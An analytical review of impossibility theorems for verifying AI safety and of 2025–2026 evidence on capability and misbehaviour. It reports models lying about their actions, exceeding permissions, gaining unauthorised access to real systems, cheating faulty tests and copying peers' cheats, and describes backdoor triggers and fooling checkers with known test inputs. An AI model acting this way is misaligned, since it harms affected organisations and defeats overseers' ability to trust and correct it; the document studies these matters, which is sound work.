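*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts impossibility theorems about AI into five groups, according to what makes a task impossible. Deduction results, such as Rice's theorem, limit what anyone can prove or compute. Induction results limit what anyone can infer from finite evidence, as in the puzzle about green and "grue" emeralds. Indistinguishability results apply when different causes produce identical observations, so even unlimited data could not tell them apart. Trade-off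 results show that several goals cannot all be fully met together, and intractability results show that a task needs too much time or memory.

The survey also records which results have proofs. It lists uncontainability as proved, citing the argument from the halting problem. It also lists proofs that superhuman AI is unpredictable and that AI is uncontrollable, but it adds a question about the definition of "superhuman" to the first and the words "under degenerate conditions" to the second. It lists the claim that people can't reliably interrupt an AI system as open, with results only under limited assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deduction results rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. This is true of a guarantee that has to cover every possible system, but the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy uses as an example does have a 100 percent guarantee.

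### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

Developers might want a fixed set of rules for judging whatever programs an AI system writes, even if they may not need to judge every possible program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this case, with an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one and decides whether it may run. One rulebook covers the permitted programs and another covers the forbidden ones. Each verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

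Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens, and the number of steps this takes is the certificate. But no checking procedure can certify every program that obeys the rule without also certifying some that break it, because such a procedure could be used to solve the halting problem.

Other rules are harder to check. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it reads. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and if one has stopped growing, the gatekeeper can't tell whether the program has finished or is just slow. No rulebook can certify exactly the programs that follow this rule, or exactly those that break it. The same is true of a rule that a program must eventually answer every request. Longer rulebooks help, but any rulebook of n bits that never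 approves a bad program also fails to approve a good one of about n bits.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians had not settled the conjecture when the paper appeared in November 2026.

The gatekeeper could simply reject this program, since nobody needs an assistant whose safety depends on an unsolved problem about primes. Pérez-Acle agrees that a gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs may not resemble the ones an AI system would write, and a system trying to get past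 the gatekeeper could write difficult ones on purpose. A gatekeeper that requires a certificate would reject those too, but it would also reject useful programs whose writers can't supply one.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend nearly that long on some programs. This is practical for a program that runs for a minute, but not for one that runs for ten years.

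### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety certificate may become worthless if a system can change its own program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers both fixed and self-modifying systems. For fixed systems with unlimited inputs, it relies on Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one particular finite system is safe, although the search may be hopelessly long. Chess is finite, for example, but has around 10^44 positions. But certifying that a property holds across all possible finite configurations is undecidable, by a theorem the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

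For self-modifying systems, let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. The theorem has three main conditions:

- What the successor does depends only on what the original program does, not on how someone wrote it.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
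- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these conditions, "Φ leaves its safety status unchanged" is itself a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that a system can be certified as permanently safe only once its behaviour has stopped changing. A small example shows that this does not follow. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with a number. Its successor first runs the old program on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the successor never answers anything. Otherwise, it answers each input with the old program's answer plus 1. This rule meets all three conditions, because the program that always answers 0 is safe and its successor is not. But a program that always answers 1 turns into one that always answers 2, then 3, and so on, so it is provably safe forever even though its behaviour changes at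 every step.

The theorem therefore rules out a general test for self-modification, but particular systems can still have lasting guarantees. Developers could also restrict Φ. If a robot can rewrite all its software except a separate speed limiter, its speed limit will still hold after every rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a small set of permitted changes, though the system would lose some ability to improve itself.

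The paper also argues that people can't solve the problem by having one AGI supervise another. A supervisor that is weaker than the system it checks will miss something, while one that is strong enough needs a supervisor of its own. To show that weak supervisors miss things, Gumbau Mezquita considers a checker that examines a finite set of inputs and approves any system that handles them correctly. Someone who knows which inputs it examines can build a system that behaves well on those and badly on all others. This is a good reason to keep the test inputs secret. But a checker that can read the system's program might find a list of the test inputs in it, and a checker that requires a proof can be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof.

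### Networks of finite size

Today's language models are finite, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) proves that, for designs that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable whether a system is aligned over all its possible inputs. But the paper notes that deployed language models are not strictly such designs, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision. For them, the relevant result is that verification is NP-hard.

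A problem belongs to the class NP if someone with the right evidence can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. "Does this network ever give an unsafe output?" is in NP, because a single bad input is enough evidence. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as any in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm quickly solves all cases of an NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it. Many cases are still manageable. For example, planning the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but parcel companies find good routes every day.

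Agarwal combines this with a second theorem to derive a trilemma. No verification procedure can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

A procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but can be extremely slow. A method that checks only a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast, and a benchmark with a pass mark is fast but may pass dangerous systems. For safety, completeness is the obvious property to give up, because rejecting some safe systems deprives developers of useful ones but hurts nobody.

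The second theorem is also narrower than it looks, because its proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs, whereas developers have access to the weights. Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a system that takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a verifier that tries only other inputs can't tell them apart. But a verifier that can look inside the system can read θ directly. The weights of a large model are much harder to interpret than a single threshold, but that difficulty is separate from the one in the theorem.

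Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 internal units. Its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verification method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of values each unit could take as the inputs vary over a rectangle. It certified rectangles covering up to 49 percent of the region, but was inconclusive for those covering 64 percent or more. For the whole region, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

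This mainly shows that the method is crude, though Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Interval bounds become looser as the rectangle grows, so a verifier could get tighter bounds by dividing the region into small rectangles and checking each one. The network was also only 95 percent accurate on a grid of points, so it may not have had the desired property everywhere.

Size is the bigger obstacle for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only try inputs has to try all of them, and that their number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 fragments. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs with structure the verifier can use, such as all strings that fit a given pattern. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows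 that even deciding whether two simplified transformers (the type of network behind most language models) behave identically can take memory that grows exponentially with their size, but it also calls for trying the methods that already work on ordinary software.

### Where Yao's complexity theorem applies

Perhaps developers could settle for verifying that failures are rare. Yao claims that this is intractable too, even for the very low failure rates that aviation demands. The proof starts from logic. The formula "a or not a" is a tautology, because it is true whatever the value of a. The formula "a or b or c" isn't, because it is false when all three are false. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that one counterexample quickly settles a "no", but nobody knows of short evidence that would settle every "yes". The proof has four steps:

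1. Take any formula with m variables. Build a system that receives m bits, evaluates the formula, and acts safely if the formula is true and unsafely if it is false.
2. The system is safe on every input only if the formula is a tautology.
3. If the formula isn't a tautology, at least one of the 2^m inputs is unsafe. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure rate is then at least 2^(−m).
4. Choose a threshold ε below 2^(−m). A verifier that can decide whether the failure rate is at most ε can now tell whether the formula is a tautology, so its task is at least as hard as a coNP-complete problem.

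The system built from "a or b or c" fails on one input in eight. A verifier with a threshold of 0.1 would reject it, which would show that the formula isn't a tautology. A verifier with a threshold of 0.2 would accept both this system and one built from a tautology, so its verdict wouldn't distinguish them. The proof therefore works only for thresholds below 2^(−m).

Yao writes that a tolerance of one failure in a billion lies in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the hard region shrinks as the system's input grows:

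| Input bits (m) | Possible inputs | Proof covers thresholds below | Covers one in a billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 9.5 × 10^−7 | Yes |
| 29 | 537 million | 1.9 × 10^−9 | Yes |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 9.3 × 10^−10 | No |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | No |

The proof covers the aviation figure only for systems with at most 29 input bits, and a computer can usually test every input of such a system, since there are at most 537 million. For larger systems, Yao's claim doesn't follow from the theorem. Deciding exactly which side of a threshold a failure rate is on may be hard for other reasons, but enough random tests can distinguish a rate of zero from one well above the threshold.

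Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice, and replies that a capable system with bad aims will look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about rare inputs, but the theorem is about the worst system anyone could give a verifier, not the worst input for a particular system. Developers can choose a system that is easier to verify.

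This reply is weaker if someone has designed the system to resist verification. Yao describes a system with a hidden trigger that depends on a secret cryptographic key. This system is unsafe on about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it, but a rarer trigger would be much harder to find. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. These examples show that hidden behaviour can be practically impossible to detect from outside, but not that ordinary training produces it.

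### Predicting a more capable agent

Without a proof that an advanced system is safe, one alternative is to predict what it will do. The usual argument that people can't do this starts from the supposition that a system is better than any human at running a company and that a person can foresee every decision it will make. That person could make the same decisions and run the company just as well, which contradicts the assumption that the system is better.

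This argument rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting results. A beginner who plays against the best chess engine can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, because it is good at chess and winning is its objective. The beginner can also predict that each of the engine's bishops will stay on squares of the colour it started on, because the program allows only legal moves.

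Predicting that an AI agent will succeed is reassuring only if its aims are good. If they aren't, greater skill makes a bad result more predictable. If the agent has no means of breaking a rule, predicting that it will keep the rule doesn't require knowing its plans. If the agent only learned the rule in training, the prediction depends on evidence about how it behaves.

Another version of the argument comes from computability theory. *Free Agency and Determinism* describes a proof by the physicist Seth Lloyd that no program can predict the decisions of every possible decision-making program, even if they are all deterministic. If the decisions have a time limit, prediction is possible in principle, but some decisions take at least about as long to predict as to make. An overseer could, for example, run a copy of an agent in isolation and watch what it does. The overseer wouldn't have to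 be as clever as the agent, but would need as much computing power. The copy would also have to receive the same inputs as the original, and it might behave differently if it could tell that it was in a test.

### Building the proof with the program

Most of these theorems concern a verifier that must judge a finished system. Engineers can instead design a system to be easy to verify. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But they point out that developers could build infinitely many provably aligned models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They argue that alignment should come from a system's architecture rather than be imposed later on an arbitrary model. They also want to require every model to reach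 a final state in finite time.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that this does not remove the difficulty, because checking one finite system can still take an impossible amount of computation, and checking all possible finite systems remains undecidable. The point about computation is fair, but a developer needs a certificate only for the system it is about to sell.

Making a program halt is easy, but it achieves less than the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests. A timer can stop any program after an hour. Language models already do a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment they produce, and developers can limit the number of fragments. But a model that always halts can still write instructions for making a poison. The harder part of the proposal is finding operations whose safety carries over to everything built from them. A network consists mostly of operations such as multiplying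 two numbers, which are neither aligned nor misaligned.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more developed version of this approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm per year.

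For software that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would be a set of equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that, on any given day, the chance of blood sugar falling dangerously low is less than one in 100,000. The verifier would prove that the software meets this specification for every pattern of meals that the equations allow.

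The main objection is that such a guarantee depends on an accurate world model and a complete specification. If the equations leave out exercise, which also lowers blood sugar, a patient who exercises could collapse even though the proof is valid. A pump that never delivers insulin also meets this specification, which doesn't mention high blood sugar.

Developers can partly answer the objection about the world model by making the model cover a wider range of conditions. For an insulin pump, they could allow for any amount of exercise within wide limits, and the proof would hold as long as the patient's actual exercise stayed within them. But as the limits widen, fewer doses can be proved safe, and eventually the only provably safe dose may be none. This approach suits insulin pumps, and researchers have already proved limits on the behaviour of small networks for avoiding collisions between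 aircraft. It is much less promising for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has equations for how a person will respond to a persuasive message.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proving things about software used to take an enormous amount of work. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. In 2026, AI models proved major open problems in mathematics, writing the proofs in languages such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. The same skill should greatly reduce the work of proving things about software.

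Machine-checked proof also weakens the claim that only an equally capable system can supervise an advanced one. Finding a proof may require extraordinary ability, but a small, well-understood program can check it. People could have an AI system they don't trust write a program and a proof that the program never sends data to an outside address. If the proof passes the check, they can rely on that property without trusting the system. The system still couldn't take a safe action if it failed to prove the action safe within the time allowed, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as the method's drawback.

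Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help if no short proof exists. If coNP problems lack short evidence for some "yes" answers, as most experts believe, then some safe networks have no short proof of safety. An AI system might avoid this problem by writing ordinary code to replace the network or check its outputs, but people use networks largely for tasks that ordinary code does badly.

A valid proof can also rest on a premise that often fails. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked certificates for software built around language models. One concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The certificate is sound, but it depends on an inequality that held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs and only 20 to 30 percent of short adversarial queries, where the guarantee mattered most.

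Checking a proof by computer also doesn't show that its assumptions are reasonable. Yao reports that work is in progress to check the core theorems of *The Alignment Trap* in Lean. Lean would reject the faulty proof that the safe settings have no volume, but it would accept Yao's axiom about how thin the safe set is, because an axiom needs no proof.

The hardest part is stating what "safe" means. Safety rules rarely have the kind of precise, agreed statement that a famous conjecture usually has long before anyone proves it, and even a careful definition can miss something. Pérez-Acle's secrecy rule, for example, compares what a program publishes but not when. A program could follow the rule and still reveal a secret by pausing before each line if it has read one memo but not if it has read the other.

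AI systems can help draft specifications and look for gaps in them. But people still have to decide whether a draft captures what they want, and an untrustworthy system might propose one that is easy to satisfy. Easier proofs will therefore help most with rules that people can already state exactly, such as a limit on payments or a list of files that a program may change. For a rule such as "do not manipulate the user", premise 4 still holds, mainly because nobody has written down exactly what would have to be proved.

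## Whether more capable AI models misbehave more

Without a proof of safety, developers have to judge an advanced model largely by its behaviour. If the freedom argument is right, more capable models should do more harm. Researchers and AI companies published a good deal of evidence about this in 2025 and 2026, and it is mixed. It is also easy to misread, because a model can behave better than its predecessor and still do more damage.

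### Rate, exposure and severity

The harm a model does depends on how often it misbehaves (its rate), how many tasks people give it and of what kind (its exposure), and how bad each failure is (its severity). For tasks of a single kind,

expected harm = rate × number of tasks × average loss per failure

Suppose an old model misbehaves on one task in 1,000, and a company gives it 10,000 tasks a month, so it misbehaves 10 times a month. A new model misbehaves a tenth as often per task, so the company trusts it with twenty times as many tasks, and it misbehaves 20 times a month. If the new model also has access to larger accounts, so that its average failure costs $3,000 instead of $1,000, the monthly loss rises from $10,000 to $60,000.

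A model's overall failure rate also depends on the tasks it is given. Suppose the old model fails on 0.1 percent of routine tasks and 2 percent of difficult ones, and the new model halves both rates. If one in ten of the old model's tasks is difficult, its overall rate is 0.29 percent. If half of the new model's tasks are difficult, its overall rate is 0.53 percent, so it would seem to behave worse to someone who saw only the overall rates. Researchers need to give both models the same tasks to compare their behaviour, but to compare risk they need to use the tasks that people actually give each model.

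The severity of misbehavior is evidence about premise 2 of the freedom argument, that the worst outcomes get worse as capability grows. Premise 4, that training and checking always leave some harmful freedoms unconstrained, relates to how often models misbehave. Measurements on today's models can't prove or refute that safety is impossible, because a rate that has fallen for five generations may stop falling, and a rising rate may reflect a training mistake that developers later correct. But the argument also depends on the forecast that methods of control will improve more slowly than the stakes rise, and trends in real models are some of the best evidence about that.

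### A better-behaved model that carries more risk

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned release so far, by a significant margin. The company also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic explains this with an analogy. An experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and go with that guide to more dangerous places. For AI models, the company gives three reasons why capability can have the same effect:

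- When a more capable model acts on bad aims, or badly misunderstands a request, it can do more harm.
- It often uses complex tools in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so casual oversight becomes more difficult.
- It can do useful work with more autonomy and more powerful affordances, which gives users a reason to watch it less closely.

The first reason is a version of premise 2. The third depends on what people choose to do, since a company could buy a better model and supervise it as closely as the old one. But Anthropic reports that it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more affordances and less human interaction than it had allowed earlier models.

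According to Anthropic, behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and so did the success rate of attempts to misuse the model. *Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that destructive actions fell from 25 percent to 0.8 percent over two generations. Exposure and severity together would therefore have to grow more than about 31 times before the harm from such actions increased. That could happen if engineers who used to ask for a few lines of code now leave a model in charge of a server overnight. But Anthropic's argument is qualitative and doesn't establish growth of that size.

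During internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. These versions generally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task for a user, and in rare cases they seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that they were not pursuing hidden goals. It adjusted the training several times and saw no equally severe misbehaviour from the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. The remaining misbehaviour is consistent with premise 4, but training did reduce the harmful behaviour.

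Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model divides the risk differently. To cause harm in the ways the company considers, a model has to attempt something harmful and succeed. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely, while greater capability can make success more likely. Suppose an old model makes a harmful attempt once in 10,000 tasks and succeeds in 1 percent of those attempts, or once per million tasks. If a new model makes a tenth as many attempts but succeeds in 20 percent of them, it succeeds twice per million tasks.

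Overall, Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It noted that the model's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at getting round restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the Opus and Mythos models, similarly describes alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they deserve some weight because Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that risk has not risen.

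### Comparisons between models

Developers' comparisons of successive models mostly show that newer models behave better. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in most measures of alignment. It took reckless or destructive actions much less often, refused needlessly much less often, and was much less likely than any predecessor to leave flaws in code unmentioned. Anthropic found that the later Claude Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

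A more capable model can behave worse than its predecessor in some ways, as the next version of Astra did. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at completing challenging tasks from start to finish without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than its predecessor with users about which actions it had and hadn't taken. She said it was also worse at staying within its permissions, because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking and at times used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the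 same month, and describes GPT-6.1 Astra as an expected major improvement on it.

This case supports the freedom argument better than a general rise in errors would, because both faults concern how a model uses its freedom of action. A model that never waits for permission finishes more tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks could teach it not to wait, as Goodhart's law would suggest. This is only a possible explanation. OpenAI's tests did catch the problem before release.

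The cancellation also shows why comparing released models can be misleading. If companies withhold the models that do badly in safety tests, the released ones will behave well even if training often goes wrong. That is good for users but makes it harder to learn how capability affects behaviour. Developers also change their training methods with each model, so an improvement may be due to better alignment training that outweighed a harmful effect of capability. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train models of different capability in exactly the same way.

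Ma, Zhu and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving eight models the same tasks. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, wrote 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones for AI agents with access to 53 simulated tools, such as a web search and a payment system. The harmful tasks varied in the number of steps they needed and in how well they disguised their purpose. For each model, the researchers recorded how often it refused a harmful task and what share of the harmful steps it carried out. The results for seven of the models were:

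| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74% | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 79% |

The larger models were not consistently safer or more dangerous than the smaller ones. GPT-5 and its smaller version did about equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, while both large Qwen models did better than the small one. The two large Qwen models are the most informative pair. They are the same size, and Ma and colleagues rank them as the two most capable in the study, yet one refused almost three times as many harmful tasks as the other. Ma and colleagues conclude that capability magnifies a model's existing safety profile. A capable model with fragile safety training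 is the most dangerous, because it can reliably carry out a complicated harmful plan.

The magnifier idea is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it. The study also measured whether models refuse harmful requests from people, not whether they do harm unprompted, and a model could behave well in one case and badly in the other.

Two other findings matter for the freedom argument. When Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the tasks were potentially harmful, the models rated the probability of harm above 99 percent, yet several then carried out most of the harmful steps. A model that recognises harm therefore won't necessarily avoid it. Some models also seemed safer on longer tasks only because they couldn't complete them, and their failure looked like a refusal. That protection disappears as models improve, so a more capable model can do more harm than a less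 capable one with the same inclinations.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

How often a model misbehaves depends on where people use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often AI agents cheated on programming problems, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. It found that the rate depended heavily on what the agents had seen other agents do.

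Each problem came with a set of tests for the agent's code, one of which was faulty. For instance, a faulty test might require an addition program to return 5 when given 2 and 2. The agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could open a record of their teammates' submitted code. In the first round, 33 percent of the agents cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, and team agents with an empty record cheated in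 4 of 68 when it was removed.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected". Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass.

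Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

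This is good evidence for premise 4 as a statement about testing. A company that tested one agent at a time might measure a cheating rate of 7 percent and expect about 70 of 1,000 agents to cheat. If those agents worked in teams and saw one another's accepted work, more than 900 might cheat. The failures would also tend to occur together, which matters if the company relies on some agents to catch others' mistakes.

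The evidence that capability makes cheating worse is much weaker. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, from 9 to 86 percent. It raised the rate of the later GPT-5.6 Terra from 17 to 58 percent, so the newer model cheated more often without the example but was less susceptible to it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

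Warnings also reduced the cheating. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents followed its example. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat, when 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Cheating didn't always carry over to a second problem. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had encountered an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

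Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show how quickly cheating can spread under favourable conditions, but they don't measure how often it starts in ordinary work.

### Incidents and what to divide them by

In 2026 several AI models took harmful actions on real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that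 Anthropic adds to its released models.

Anthropic found three of the incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which a model might have had internet access. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

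Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off.

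These rates differ by a factor of about 25 million because they are based on different opportunities to misbehave. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no reason or means to break into anything. The lowest figure may be the most relevant to ordinary use, but the AISI figure is much closer to the rate for a model that has internet access, a difficult goal and no safeguards. Neither is a general rate of misbehaviour for Claude, and a search that relies on an AI model to recognise incidents may miss some.

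In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure gave the models opportunities to act that nobody had intended, and their inclinations determined what they did with them. The company could have prevented those four incidents by fixing the network connection, but the models would have kept the same inclinations, which another configuration error could have revealed.

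Developers can also respond to an incident by slowing down. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August, under new safety and security requirements. Here a company delayed capability until it had improved its controls, whereas in the freedom argument capability outruns control. Companies might not accept much longer delays.

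### Which training carries over

The case against premise 4 would be stronger if good behaviour that a model learned in one setting reliably carried over to others, because developers wouldn't then need to cover each harmful freedom separately. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in experiments on older Claude models, reported in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas of its own, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero. The two situations are quite different, since a person can advise a friend well about temptation and still give in to it.

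Training on stories in which AI systems behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues instead trained a model directly on cases resembling the test, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not. That is what one would expect if the direct training taught the model to handle one kind of test, while the other material taught it something more general about how to behave.

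These results weaken the claim that developers have to train against each harmful action separately, but they don't show how far the benefit extends. A model with a rate of about zero on one test may still fail in situations the test doesn't cover, and the experiments used older models.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more cautious in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, because their direct training also failed to carry over. Together, the two suggest that broad generalisation is possible but that developers can't yet rely on it. Supporters of the freedom argument can point to the narrow cases, but they need a further reason to think that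 training methods won't improve.

According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview was generally less inclined than its predecessors to undermine safeguards. But when external testers began a conversation with text that showed the model already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue, a difference that an average over ordinary conversations would not show.

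### Consistent failures and erratic ones

The danger of a failure also depends on whether it is systematic. An AI system that makes random mistakes will sometimes do serious damage, but one that consistently pursues a bad aim can combine many small actions into a plan. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common.

They used a standard way of dividing error into two parts. If a model attempts the same task many times, its bias is the error that remains in its average answer, and its variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. In the simplest case,

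average squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call a model's failures incoherent to the extent that its errors come from variance rather than bias. Suppose a user asks an agent to set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it sets 23 degrees every time, the average squared error is 9, and all of it comes from bias. If it sets 17 degrees half the time and 23 degrees the other half, the average squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance. The first agent behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong temperature, while the second is unreliable.

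In all the tasks and models Hägele and colleagues studied, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

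This is evidence against the view that a capable system reliably turns every new freedom towards one harmful end. It isn't evidence that total harm will fall, since industrial accidents can kill thousands of people. The measure is also the share of error that comes from variance, not the total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 while its variance rises from 2 to 3, that share rises from 20 to 75 percent, even though total error falls from 10 to 4. A model that deliberately did harm once in a million tasks would also hardly affect these averages.

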